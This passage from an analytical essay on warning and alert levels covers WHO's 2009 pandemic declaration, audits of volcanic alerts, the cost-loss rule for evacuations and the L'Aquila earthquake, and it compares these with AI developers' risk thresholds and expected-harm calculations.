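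But the people who died were much younger. In the United States, 87 per cent of them were under 65. Children were seven times as likely to die as in a typical season, and working-age adults were 12 times as likely. A single word such as "moderate" has to describe both a fairly ordinary number of deaths and a very unusual group of victims.

### Severity in the first weeks

WHO's advisers considered a severity scale in 2008 but expected early data to be too poor, and to vary too much between countries, to support one. The United States already had such a scale, the Pandemic Severity Index. Its five classes depended mainly on the share of patients who die, from less than 0.1 per cent in the lowest class to more than 2 per cent in the highest.

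The case counts that WHO published on May 18, 2009, show what would have happened if somebody had used this index on raw figures:

| Country | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Deaths as share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 3,103 | 68 | 2.2% |
| United States | 5,123 | 5 | just under 0.1% |

The Mexican figure falls in the highest class, in the range usually estimated for the 1918 pandemic, and the American figure falls in the lowest, although the virus was the same. A country that first notices an outbreak among patients with severe pneumonia will have tested few of the mild cases, so its death rate looks too high. An early rate can also look too low, because some patients already in the count may still die. Hospital admissions were no more reliable, because Mexico at first admitted every case to slow the spread, and some countries admitted all pregnant women who caught the virus.

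Better clinical data still looked alarming. Among 899 patients admitted to Mexican hospitals up to June 1, 58 became critically ill and 41 per cent of those died, or about 24 people. That is 2.7 per cent of the patients admitted, but calculating the death rate among everyone infected would also require knowing how many stayed at home. As late as August, an American presidential advisory council published a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The middle of that range was five times the later estimate.

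In its 2009 guidance, WHO promised an early severity assessment on a three-step scale, and Chan was trying to give one when she called the pandemic "moderate". But WHO had never defined the steps in numbers. It also used words such as "mild" both for one patient's illness and for the pandemic as a whole. The review committee accepted that severity was hard to measure but still considered the lack of a consistent, understandable measure a serious fault.

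### The sentence on the web page

From 2003, WHO's web page on pandemic preparedness said that an influenza pandemic causes epidemics worldwide "with enormous numbers of deaths and illness". A CNN reporter asked about this on May 4, 2009, and WHO removed the phrase the same day without noting the change. In 2010 the Council of Europe cited the deletion when it alleged that WHO had changed its definition of a pandemic so that it could declare one without showing that the disease was severe. WHO replied that the sentence was a description, had never been part of its formal definition, and had no bearing on its decision to declare a pandemic.

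Doshi, then a researcher in the history of science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared the web page with WHO's guidelines of 1999, 2005 and 2009 and found each side partly right. WHO had never written a formal definition, so it could not have changed one. It declared the pandemic using the criteria for phase 6, which did not depend on the sentence on the web page.

But WHO's defence also had weaknesses. WHO claimed the sentence had been on its website "for some months", when it had been at the top of the page for more than six years. It also presented its criteria as hard to bend, although it had recently changed them. The 2005 guidelines required a new subtype of influenza, and the 2009 virus belonged to an old one, H1N1. The 2009 guidelines required only a new "reassortant", a virus that combines genes from existing strains.

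WHO had been working on the new guidelines since November 2007 and had put a draft out for public comment in October 2008, long before anybody knew of the virus. This change could still easily look like a manoeuvre, because WHO published the guidelines on April 25, the day the emergency committee first met.

The review committee also concluded that none of the three sets of guidelines made severity a requirement. That conclusion is questionable for the 1999 version, under which WHO was to declare a pandemic once the pattern of disease showed that "serious morbidity and mortality" was likely in at least one group of people. The 2005 version listed severity among the factors for moving between phases 3, 4 and 5. Only the 2009 version clearly separated severity from spread. A health official who had learned the earlier guidelines therefore had some reason to expect a pandemic to be severe.

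Specialists were less likely to be misled. *Issues around the definitions and severity of pandemic influenza*, a commentary by the EU's disease-control agency (ECDC), points out that the standard dictionary of epidemiology defines a pandemic by its geographic extent and the number of people affected. The agency attributes part of the confusion to less informed readers who mistook a description for a definition. That explains little about the governments, whose own experts had written plans for a catastrophe. The review committee put more of the blame on WHO, which had invited suspicion by changing the page without announcing it and by keeping the names of its emergency committee's members secret.

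### Contracts tied to phase 6

The wording on the web page mattered more because some governments had signed advance-purchase agreements for vaccine that took effect when WHO declared phase 6. Britain had signed such agreements with two manufacturers in 2007.

Governments had a good reason to sign vaccine contracts that started automatically at phase 6. Influenza vaccine takes months to make, and in 2009 the first doses were ready about five months after governments placed their orders. An automatic contract saves the weeks a government would otherwise spend negotiating while others join the queue. Phase 6 was a convenient trigger because it was public and WHO had defined it in advance.

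Planners had based the size of the response on a different disease, H5N1 bird flu, which they had spent a decade preparing for. It had killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections but rarely spread from person to person. According to Doshi, even forecasts described as the best case assumed four to 30 times as many deaths as seasonal influenza causes. National plans based on such assumptions contained only one response, suited to a severe disease. Sustained outbreaks in one more part of the world were then enough to trigger it, regardless of how severe the illness was.

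Trials later showed that most people needed one dose of vaccine instead of two, and in some countries the public lost interest before the supply was ready. Governments ended up with millions of unused doses.

A contract tied to severity might not have worked better. The review committee found that severity remained very uncertain well after the date by which countries had to order vaccine. A government that waited for proof of severe disease would have been last in line for vaccine, and if the disease had been severe, its people would have gone without it. The main weakness was that so many plans had only one decision point. A contract could start production at phase 6 and let the buyer reduce the order by a fixed date, once better figures on severity were available. The buyer would pay something for this option because the manufacturer would bear part of the risk.

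ECDC's *WHO's Final Report on the functioning of the International Health Regulations (IHR)* likewise criticizes plans in general as inflexible and designed for a severe pandemic.

### What WHO changed

The review committee found no evidence that vaccine companies had influenced WHO's decisions. Two of its 15 recommendations concern what a level should measure. They call for WHO to cut the scale to perhaps three phases (baseline, alert and pandemic) and to develop separate measures of severity. The committee wanted these measures to cover hospital admissions, deaths, vulnerable groups and the strain on health services, to define words such as "mild" numerically, and to state how uncertain each estimate is. It also wanted WHO and its member countries to use the measures in every influenza season, so that they would have practice and a baseline before the next pandemic. The word "pandemic"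 should continue to refer only to spread.

Doshi disagreed on the last point. He argued that if a pandemic need not be severe, there is no reason to plan for it separately from ordinary influenza. This is a good argument against having a single plan for every pandemic, but it is less convincing about when to call an outbreak a pandemic, because officials can usually establish that a virus has spread to several regions long before they know what share of patients it kills.

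In 2013 WHO replaced the six phases with four: interpandemic, alert, pandemic and transition. According to Medical Xpress, a WHO expert described the new guidance as "very much risk-based", but the pandemic phase is still a "period of global spread of human influenza caused by a new subtype". The main change is in how countries respond to a phase, since WHO now encourages each country to assess its own risk and plan its own measures. Read literally, the new definition of the pandemic phase would exclude the 2009 virus, because H1N1 was not a new subtype.

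WHO introduced the separate severity measure in 2017. WHO asks countries to rate how easily influenza is spreading, how seriously ill it makes people and how much it burdens society and health services. Countries compare each rating with earlier seasons, much as the review committee had proposed.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations, which countries adopted in 2024 and which took effect in September 2025, let WHO's director-general declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the public health emergency of international concern. The communicable disease in question must have done, or be at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely in several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require fast, coordinated international action that involves the whole of government and society.

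The new level therefore requires considering a disease's consequences, including the strain on hospitals, as well as its spread. On June 11, 2009, the condition for spread was clearly met, but it is doubtful that the one for consequences was, because WHO judged that hospitals in most countries were coping. A director-general could still have cited a "high risk" that they soon would not, so the new wording leaves plenty of room for judgement.

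In 2022, the United States had also proposed an "intermediate public health alert" for events that deserved international attention but did not meet the criteria for an emergency. The text that countries adopted in 2024 does not include it. WHO's formal scale therefore gained a level above the existing emergency but no lower level for early warnings.

### What the developers' AI levels measure

AI developers' levels raise the same question. Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the cyber levels of the three main American developers and sorted them by whether they describe an ability or an outcome. Extended to Anthropic's thresholds, the comparison looks like this:

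| Level | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Help the model could give people with basic technical training |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Whether the model could replace rare, world-leading specialists |
| Anthropic, automated research | Whether AI research has been automated, or its pace has doubled and stayed there |
| OpenAI, High and Critical in cybersecurity | Attacks the model can carry out or automate |
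| Google DeepMind, cyber | Whether the model's help would add expected harm "at severe scale" |

CB-1 and CB-2 refer to harm, since they specify a kind of user and a catastrophic weapon. But they do not depend on how many such users exist, how many want a weapon, or whether any can get access to the model. A model that only 50 vetted scientists may use and a model that anybody can download could both be past CB-1. OpenAI's levels are even closer to measuring ability alone. A model can reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold, according to Anterola and colleagues, because it may be able to carry out an attack that would add little to the harm criminals already cause.

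Anthropic had no cyber threshold to compare. It had postponed the decision on one in an earlier version of its policy, and it dropped the category in February 2026.

The test for automated research is different because the twofold speed-up is something a company observes in the world, like the spread of a virus, rather than a task that a tester can set a model. Like WHO's phases, the threshold measures how fast something is moving without measuring its severity. AI progress could double in pace for a year without injuring anybody. The concern is what that progress might produce and how little time would be left to respond.

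### Starting from expected harm

Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum threshold for all developers and take expected harm as the basis for cyber and biological misuse. For each kind of attack, they multiply three quantities:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without the AI model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. They then multiply that difference by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if the public can use the model over the internet and lower if only vetted customers can. It may be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

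Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, 2 per cent succeed and each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly harm is $200 million. With a new model they make 15,000 attempts and 4 per cent succeed, which raises the harm to $600 million. If the model is open to the public, it therefore adds $400 million. An exposure factor of 0.05 for vetted customers lowers the added harm to $20 million, and a factor of 1.5 for published weights raises it to $600 million. In this invented example, the same abilities can justify very different precautions depending on who has access to the model.

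Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their benchmark is the $1 billion in damage that appears in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. They calculate that the developer of a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to stay below the benchmark. This implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year.

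Neither number deserves much weight. Anterola and colleagues chose the attack volumes, success rates and exposure factors themselves and present the result as an illustration. They also acknowledge that California's figure is for a single incident, while theirs is an annual total. Their estimate for public access exceeds $1 billion across their whole range for the cost of cybercrime, but whether access for vetted customers would be acceptable depends on the assumptions. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

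For automated research, they would measure AI progress, establish its normal trend and look for a model that breaks the trend, again without using expected harm. They believe this approach already fits the language of all three companies.

### The case for measuring ability alone

A developer can test a model's abilities before anybody outside the company has used it. Expected harm depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as how many criminals will try to use the model, how well the safeguards will hold and how quickly defenders will adapt. Health officials had the same difficulty judging severity in May 2009. Waiting for this information would often make the warning too late, while basing the level on a forecast would give the developer many assumptions to adjust. A company under pressure to release a model could move it below the threshold by assuming that its customer vetting works a little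 better.

Exposure can also change while the model's abilities stay the same. A company may later open a restricted model to the public, or a thief may steal the weights. The earlier estimate of harm then no longer applies.

Anterola and colleagues themselves base their proposed trigger on ability. Their lowest cyber threshold is a test in which a model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network using at most 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). No model from before 2026 had completed it. GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten. They argue that this change from never to sometimes would justify the threshold even if their dollar figures were wrong. They use the expected-harm calculation to show why the threshold matters and which forms of release need scrutiny.

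But a model's measured ability depends on how many tokens it can use. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results on this test by up to 59 per cent, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails today may pass with a higher limit. With so few runs, chance also affects the result. To guard against a lucky result, Anterola and colleagues would count a model as past the threshold only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. With the method they name, the Clopper–Pearson interval, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. It is about 0.25 per cent for one success in ten, so the rule doesn't protect against a single fluke. A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate of up to about 31 per cent.

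Their threshold also no longer works as an early warning, because models passed it in spring 2026. They propose higher thresholds for finding security flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended networks. The Zero Energy results in December are relevant to the network threshold.

Adding a second measure would not be enough. WHO announced a severity assessment on the day it declared phase 6, but the vaccine contracts referred only to the phase. Each precaution has to depend on the quantity that makes it necessary. A developer should secure a model's weights according to what the model can do, because a thief is not bound by the terms of release. It should decide how strictly to vet customers, and whether to publish the weights, based on the harm that each form of access is likely to add. It can revise that estimate as evidence of real misuse comes in.

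## How often are alert levels right, and how many false alarms are worth accepting?

An alert level that measures the right thing still has to rise before the danger arrives to protect anyone. Volcanoes are useful for checking how often alerts come in time, because observatories publish dated alert levels and most eruptions have a known start date.

### An audit of 194 eruptions

In *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014) gathered the alert levels around 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries from 1990 to 2013. They tracked the alert level from 30 days before each eruption until the eruption ended, and sorted the results into five classes. A sixth class covers alerts that an observatory raised and later lowered without an eruption.

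| Class | What the alert level did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Stayed where it was before and during the eruption | 75 |
| Too late | Rose only after the eruption had begun | 76 |
| Premature | Rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 |
| Almost | Rose before the eruption, but not to a high alert | 28 |
| Timely | Rose in steps and was suitably high when the eruption began | 10 |
| Unrest without eruption | Rose and later fell, with no eruption | about 60 |

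The last number is an estimate from their finding that such episodes made up 33 per cent of all alerts.

Winson and colleagues count alerts rated "Almost" or "Timely" as accurate. By that standard, 38 of the 194 eruptions had accurate alerts, a share they report as 19 per cent and call disconcertingly low. In 151 cases the alert level rose only after the eruption had begun, if at all.

They get a higher figure, 55 per cent (about 98 of 179), by counting alerts instead of eruptions and treating every alert during unrest without eruption as appropriate. But this count leaves out the 75 eruptions that had no alert. Including them lowers the share to about 39 per cent.

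An alert that isn't followed by an eruption may still be appropriate, depending on what it told people. The middle levels of most scales mean only that the volcano is restless, and Winson and colleagues checked the reports and found that these volcanoes were restless. A mayor who had evacuated a village because of such an alert would still call it a false alarm. Observatories could also easily inflate the 55 per cent by issuing an alert for every minor tremor.

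Winson and colleagues advise observatories to raise alert levels more freely because late and missing alerts far outnumber premature ones. But an eruption eventually followed each of the five premature alerts, so the 60 or so alerts with no eruption are a better measure of the false alarms that come with raising levels freely. The 151 late and missing alerts outnumber those too.

### Why some volcanoes give better warning

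Observatories did better with large eruptions. About 30 per cent of eruptions that reached at least 3 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, which runs from 0 to 8, had an accurate alert. A small eruption may be just a puff of ash or a steam explosion, with hardly any signs beforehand.

Alert accuracy also depends on whether a volcano's vent is open or closed. At an open vent, magma can reach the surface without breaking much rock. At a closed vent, it first has to fracture rock or clear a blocked conduit, which seismometers can detect. Alerts were accurate for 29 per cent of eruptions at closed vents and 15 per cent at open ones. But magma often starts to rise and then stops, which is probably why 42 per cent of alerts at closed vents were not followed by an eruption, compared with 28 per cent at open vents.

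Equipment made the largest difference. Where an observatory had only one or two seismometers near the volcano, 14 per cent of its alerts for eruptions were accurate, compared with 43 per cent where it had three or four seismometers and instruments for ground movement and gas. A second or third kind of measurement helps scientists tell rising magma from harmless shaking, and Winson and colleagues assume that better-equipped observatories also have more trained staff. The size of the difference is uncertain because they rated each volcano by its latest equipment, even for eruptions that happened before it was installed. Only four volcanoes had research-grade networks, too few to show whether adding more instruments would help further.

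### Alaska's record

Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018), in *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*, scored a single observatory on 53 eruptions between 1989 and 2017:

| Volcano's monitoring | Notice before the eruption | Notice only after it began | No notice at the time | Eruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working seismic network | 7 | 14 | 0 | 21 |
| No such network | 2 | 20 | 10 | 32 |

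Most of these researchers worked at the observatory, so it was largely assessing its own work, but they published every case and their scoring rules. They counted any notice given during the unrest as a success, however early it came.

The observatory forecast all four large eruptions at monitored volcanoes that had been quiet for more than 15 years, with lead times ranging from about 18 hours to 130 days. Frequently active volcanoes were much harder to forecast. Although Okmok had a dense network of instruments, it produced less than two hours of clear warning earthquakes before a large eruption in 2008. The observatory had never forecast the start of an eruption at Pavlof, where magma rises through a hot, open conduit.

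Cameron and colleagues count a false alarm only when the observatory went to Red, the top of its colour scale, and no eruption followed. They found one in nearly three decades. After Mount Spurr erupted in the summer of 1992, the observatory twice announced that another large eruption was likely within 24 to 48 hours, and they count the two announcements as a single episode. The observatory gave advance notice of unrest at monitored volcanoes 24 times, and an eruption followed 7 times, or 29 per cent. If an alert for unrest counts as a warning of an eruption, 17 of those 24 warnings were false alarms.

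### Mount Spurr again, 2024–25

Magma began rising under Mount Spurr, 120 kilometres west of Anchorage, in early 2024. In October the observatory raised the alert level from Normal to Advisory, as The Independent reports, because earthquakes had increased and satellite data showed the ground deforming. In March 2025 the observatory measured much more volcanic gas and said an eruption was likely, though not certain. It expected one within weeks or months, according to Alaska Public Media's *Mount Spurr activity continues to decline, but officials say eruption still possible* (2025), but activity started to fall in mid-April.

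On June 13, the Alaska Volcano Observatory (2025) wrote in its weekly update that the magma seemed to have stalled. On August 20, it returned the alert level to Normal and called the chance of an eruption in the near term "extremely low" (*AVO/USGS Volcanic Activity Notice*, 2025).

This one episode isn't enough to tell whether the March forecast was wrong, because "likely" allows for no eruption perhaps three or four times in ten. To check how accurately the observatory uses the word, someone would have to collect every case in which it called an eruption likely and count how often one followed.

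Counting false alarms also requires deciding how long to wait for the event. Unrest at Rabaul in Papua New Guinea between 1983 and 1985 cost more than $22 million and ended without an eruption, but the volcano erupted ten years later. Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann (2013), in *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century*, found that the median run-up to an eruption was about a month for stratovolcanoes, which are steep cones, and almost five months for broad shield volcanoes. An auditor who judged every warning after 30 days would record some correct ones as false alarms.

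### Guadeloupe, 1976

One of the costliest volcanic crises of the 20th century took place at La Soufrière, on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe. *Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs it almost day by day. Earthquakes had been increasing for a year before a steam explosion on July 8, 1976, darkened the sky for 20 minutes. About 25,000 people fled without waiting for an evacuation order.

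Scientists disagreed about whether new magma was rising. Haroun Tazieff, who ran the volcano observatories of the Paris institute responsible for La Soufrière, thought there was none and that the chance of a deadly flow of hot gas and ash was extremely low. On August 10 John Tomblin, head of the Seismic Research Unit in Trinidad, estimated a 25 per cent chance that magma was present and, if it was, a 50 per cent chance of a large eruption. That gives a 12.5 per cent chance of both. Three days later other scientists reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, a sign that magma was rising.

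Many of them also feared that the worst explosion would come early in an eruption, as at Montagne Pelée on Martinique in 1902, and leave no time to evacuate. On August 15 the prefect, the French state's representative on the island, ordered about 73,600 people out of the danger area. The next day he said the chance that nothing would happen was 1 in 10,000.

The volcano produced 26 explosions by the following March, all driven by steam, and killed nobody. The glass turned out to be from an eruption in 1530. The evacuation lasted until mid-December, and Hincks and colleagues give its cost as about $342 million at 1976 exchange rates.

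They then asked what the evidence available at the time had justified. They used a Bayesian belief network, which links hidden conditions, such as rising magma, to things an observer can measure. Suppose magma is rising in 20 per cent of such crises, and sulphur dioxide appears in 80 per cent of those but only 20 per cent of the others. In 100 crises, 16 with rising magma and 16 without it would show the gas, so detecting it raises the probability of rising magma from 20 to 50 per cent. The real network combines many observations in this way. Seven volcanologists spent two days in 2007 estimating its probabilities.

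The network's probabilities for August 31, 1976 were about 0.5 for no eruption and about 0.4 for an eruption of magma. Hincks and colleagues conclude that a formal case "could have supported" the decision to evacuate, which is a weaker claim than that the evacuation was right. The probabilities are also for a date two weeks after the evacuation order, and the experts admitted that they could not fully forget what volcanologists had learned since 1976.

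On these figures, the prefect was far too sure that there would be an eruption, and Tazieff was too sure that there would not be, although he turned out to be right. In ten crises with the same evidence, about four would have ended in an eruption of magma, so a volcanologist who always predicted none would have been right about six times.

### The cost-loss rule

Officials cannot wait until an eruption is certain, so they need to know how probable it must be before they act. Suppose a protective action costs C whether or not the eruption comes, and prevents a loss L if it does. With p as the probability of an eruption, the average costs are:

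acting: C

not acting: p × L

Damage that nobody can prevent is the same in both cases and cancels out. Acting is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, which means when

p > C / L

In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, Papale credits Warner Marzocchi and Gordon Woo with bringing this kind of analysis to volcanic evacuations. If an evacuation costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 50, officials should order it once the probability of that loss passes 2 per cent. At exactly 2 per cent, 49 of every 50 evacuations will on average be false alarms, and the town breaks even because the 50 evacuations cost 50 units and the one that was needed saves 50. At 10 per cent, 45 of every 50 will on average be false alarms, but the five that were needed save 250 units for the same cost of 50, leaving the town 200 units better off than if it had never evacuated.

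The rule can also be used to choose a trigger. In the earlier invented example of 100 episodes of unrest, an observatory that lowered its trigger from 200 earthquakes a day to 50 caught three more eruptions but raised 27 more false alarms. That is 30 extra alarms for three extra hits, so the lower trigger is worthwhile if L is more than ten times C. If C is 1 and L is 50, the combined cost and loss falls from 215 units (15 alarms and 4 misses) to 95 (45 alarms and 1 miss).

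Because the cost of the Guadeloupe evacuation is known, we can use the rule to calculate how large the potential loss had to be for evacuating to be worthwhile on average. The threshold is about $2.7 billion at Tomblin's probability of 12.5 per cent, and $855 million at the later estimate of 40 per cent. Suppose an eruption would have killed one in ten of the people in the danger area, a share chosen only for illustration. The evacuation was then worthwhile if officials valued a life at more than about $370,000 in 1976 money at the lower probability, or $116,000 at the higher one. The scientists argued publicly about whether an eruption was coming, but a one-in-eight chance may have been enough to justify evacuating.

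### Where the rule fails

The formula assumes that the action works completely. If half the people at risk stay behind or get stuck in traffic, the loss avoided drops from 50 to 25 and the threshold doubles to 4 per cent.

The rule also treats the cost as a single payment. On Guadeloupe the cost of the evacuation grew for four months, so a probability that justified leaving for a week might not have justified staying away until December. Officials can also usually choose to wait another day, which may bring better evidence or use up the time needed to get out. Papale describes a later version of the rule that accounts for this timing. When applied to a reconstruction of the 1631 eruption of Vesuvius, it lowered the threshold by 13 per cent and brought the evacuation forward by six days. In a real crisis, though, nobody knows how long is left before the eruption, so the best time to leave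 is very uncertain.

C and L have to be in the same unit, so somebody must put a price on lives. Different people may also bear C and L. A farmer who loses his livestock in an unnecessary evacuation is still worse off if the policy prevents more loss than it costs over 50 alarms, unless the government compensates him. The calculation also treats each alarm as separate, so it leaves out any drop in people's willingness to respond after a false alarm.

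Finally, the rule gives little guidance when the possible loss has no clear upper limit, because the answer depends on how large a loss someone assumes. As L grows, C / L approaches zero, and under the rule officials should act on almost any suspicion.

### Do alert levels hide the probability?

Airlines and cities have very different thresholds for acting on a warning. If a detour costs a thousandth of what an airline would lose by flying into ash, the airline should reroute once the probability reaches 0.1 per cent. A city whose evacuation costs a twentieth of the loss it prevents should wait until the probability reaches 5 per cent. At 2 per cent, the airline should reroute its flights and the city should not evacuate, but a single alert level gives both the same warning.

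For related reasons, Papale, a volcanologist at Italy's national institute for geophysics and volcanology, thinks scientists should stop using alert levels in high-risk areas. He argues that volcanoes change continuously, so the levels don't correspond to anything in nature and matter only because of the actions people attach to them. A scientist who raises the level triggers those actions and so becomes a decision-maker without a public mandate. He also objects that the levels are defined with words such as "slight", "moderate" and "intense", which leave the scientist almost complete discretion while suggesting more confidence than anyone has.

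Papale wants scientists to publish probabilities, with their uncertainty, and update them as new measurements arrive. In a 2014 exercise at Campi Flegrei, a volcanic area beside Naples, researchers did this for an imaginary crisis, calculating for each day the probability of an eruption within a week. Under Papale's proposal, elected officials would weigh these probabilities against social and economic costs and set their own thresholds for action. He doesn't object to calling those thresholds alert levels, as long as officials define them.

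Scientists sometimes let the consequences of an eruption influence the alert level. In 2013 Indonesian volcanologists kept Sinabung below the top level while ash rose 7 to 10 kilometres, because few people on the ground were in danger. Winson and colleagues report that the volcanologists waited to raise it until part of the volcano looked likely to collapse. That may have been sensible, but it meant the level no longer described only the volcano. Mount Spurr shows how a level can leave out information. It was at Advisory in both October 2024 and June 2025, although in between the observatory had called an eruption likely and then withdrawn that forecast.

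The usual defense of alert levels is that people need something simple, and Papale accepts much of it. Pilots must decide quickly, and even a small probability of ash justifies a detour because a detour does so little harm compared with a crash. He also thinks simple levels work well where few people live near a volcano and evacuation is cheap. The defense has some force in cities too, since a head teacher deciding whether to open the school has not worked out a cost-loss ratio.

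That is a reason to keep levels, but not to withhold the probability behind them. An observatory can publish both, so that users who know their own costs can set their own thresholds. A figure such as 40 per cent looks more exact than it is when it comes from seven experts, which is why Papale asks for a range. Outsiders can also check a published probability later against what happened.

### A scorecard for AI warnings

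Nobody seems to have published a comparable scorecard for AI warnings. There have been few formal declarations, and those would be hard to score. For example, Anthropic's precautionary classification of Claude Opus 4 does not show how likely the company thought it was that the model was dangerous. The date when the company's threshold for automated research was crossed is also in dispute, and an auditor using Winson and colleagues' classes would have to settle it before deciding whether the warning came too late.

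The Alaskan table is a workable model. For each event it gives the date, the type of notice, the lead time or delay, the size of the eruption and whether instruments were in place. A developer could keep a similar log, with a stated probability added:

| What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Date of the warning | March 1 |
| Event and deadline | One of our models breaks into a named test network without human help by September 1 |
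| Stated probability | 20 per cent |
| What happened | A model succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on July 14 |
| Action in the meantime | Stricter customer checks from April; release postponed by six weeks |

The last line matters more for AI than for volcanoes because a safeguard can prevent the misuse it warns about, while an evacuation cannot prevent an eruption. If a developer warns that criminals could use a model, restricts access and then sees no attacks, the warning may have been false or the restriction may have worked. The log should therefore score the claim about the model's ability separately from the claim about harm. Testers can re-examine an old model with better methods to check whether it had the ability, much as Winson and colleagues checked whether a volcano that never erupted had at least shown unrest.

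Developers would also have to log the models they tested and judged to be below a threshold. Winson and colleagues could not count the episodes of unrest in which observatories did not raise the alert level and no eruption followed, so they could not say how often observatories were right not to raise it.

One developer's log would remain too short for years to show much about the accuracy of its warnings. If a company gave ten warnings at 20 per cent and that figure was exactly right, about two of the events should happen, but there would still be an 11 per cent chance that none did. With 40 such warnings, the chance of no events would be about 1 in 7,500, so a blank record would be strong evidence that the company had overstated the danger. Reaching 40 soon would mean pooling the logs of several developers, who would first have to agree on what counts as an event.

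## What should officials say when a disaster has become more likely but is still improbable?

The volcanologists on Guadeloupe argued over probabilities of one in eight or more. Earthquake advisers rarely face odds that high. A run of small tremors can make a damaging earthquake a hundred times as likely as usual yet still very unlikely, so an official who promises that nothing will happen will nearly always be right. An Italian official made such a promise at L'Aquila in 2009. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people, and a court convicted him and six scientists of manslaughter.

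### L'Aquila before the earthquake

The Italian city of L'Aquila lies in a part of the Apennines that the country's 2004 hazard map ranks among the most dangerous. Small earthquakes began near the city in October 2008 and became more frequent in the new year. Seismologists call such a sequence a swarm when no single shock stands out. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019), which draws on over 1,100 pages of court documents, reports more than 100 tremors in March 2009 alone. Buildings cracked, and officials often closed the schools as a precaution. Interviewees told Imperiale and Vanclay that the area had no civil protection plan.

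Meanwhile, Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, was issuing earthquake predictions through the media based on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), a review the Italian government ordered from the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting after the disaster, found that no radon method had ever produced reliable predictions. It counts at least two of Giuliani's predictions, those of February 17 and March 30, as false alarms, and found no evidence that he gave the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake. His predictions still caused widespread alarm, and people had no official forecast to compare them with.

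On the morning of March 30, the region's civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 earthquake, the largest of the swarm, followed that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, head of the national Department of Civil Protection, who had read the announcement, telephoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible. He told her that her staff must never promise an end to earthquakes. In the same call he said he was sending the country's leading experts to L'Aquila as "more of a media move", because "we want to reassure and calm people". He said the experts would explain that a hundred tremors of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy and so the big one would never come.

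This is wrong, because it would take roughly 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6.3, the size of the earthquake that came a week later. If anything, a large earthquake is slightly more likely during a swarm. The assurance Bertolaso drafted was therefore false, like the one he had objected to.

### The meeting and the television interview

The Major Risks Committee, which gives the Italian government scientific advice on disasters, met in L'Aquila for an hour on the evening of March 31. Nobody recorded the discussion, and the formal minutes are dated April 6, the day of the earthquake. But a participant told Imperiale and Vanclay that the minutes match what people said.

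What most residents saw was an interview with Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, on local television. He had given it earlier that day, so when he said the scientific community had confirmed his view, he could not have been reporting the meeting. A press conference did follow the meeting, with De Bernardinis and one of the scientists, Franco Barberi, but broadcasters used the interview instead. The two accounts differ on nearly every point:

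| Subject | The scientists in the meeting | De Bernardinis on television |
|---|---|---|
| What the swarm meant | It predicted nothing | It was normal and even favourable, because it kept discharging energy |
| A large earthquake | Unlikely to follow from the swarm, but bound to happen sooner or later | No danger |
| What to do | Strengthen buildings and plan better | Have a glass of Montepulciano instead of worrying |

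The scientists' own statements were incomplete too. The committee correctly concluded that nobody could call a series of small earthquakes "a sure precursor of a strong event", but residents already knew that nothing was sure. They needed to know whether the odds had changed and by how much, and nobody in the meeting seems to have offered a figure. The committee also didn't discuss which buildings were likely to collapse, although several members had known for years how weak many of the buildings were.

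Stati closed the meeting by thanking the scientists for statements that would let her reassure the public. Late that evening, Barberi and another scientist, Mauro Dolce, each phoned Bertolaso to say the meeting had gone "as instructed". Imperiale and Vanclay conclude that it was a political stunt.

The earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on April 6. Two tremors, of magnitudes 3.5 and 3.9, had shaken the city in the hours before. Relatives of the victims later testified that their families used to go outdoors after a tremor, but that this time some stayed in bed because officials had reassured them. The earthquake killed 309 people, destroyed or made uninhabitable about 20,000 buildings, and forced more than 65,000 people to leave their homes.

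### What were the seven men convicted of?

The trial opened in September 2011. On October 22, 2012, after 31 days of hearings, Judge Marco Billi found De Bernardinis and the six scientists guilty of manslaughter and bodily harm and sentenced each to six years in prison.

In his 940-page written reasons, reported by Blitz Quotidiano, Billi found the committee's risk assessment approximate, generic and ineffective, and held that the resulting information had wrongly reassured many people.

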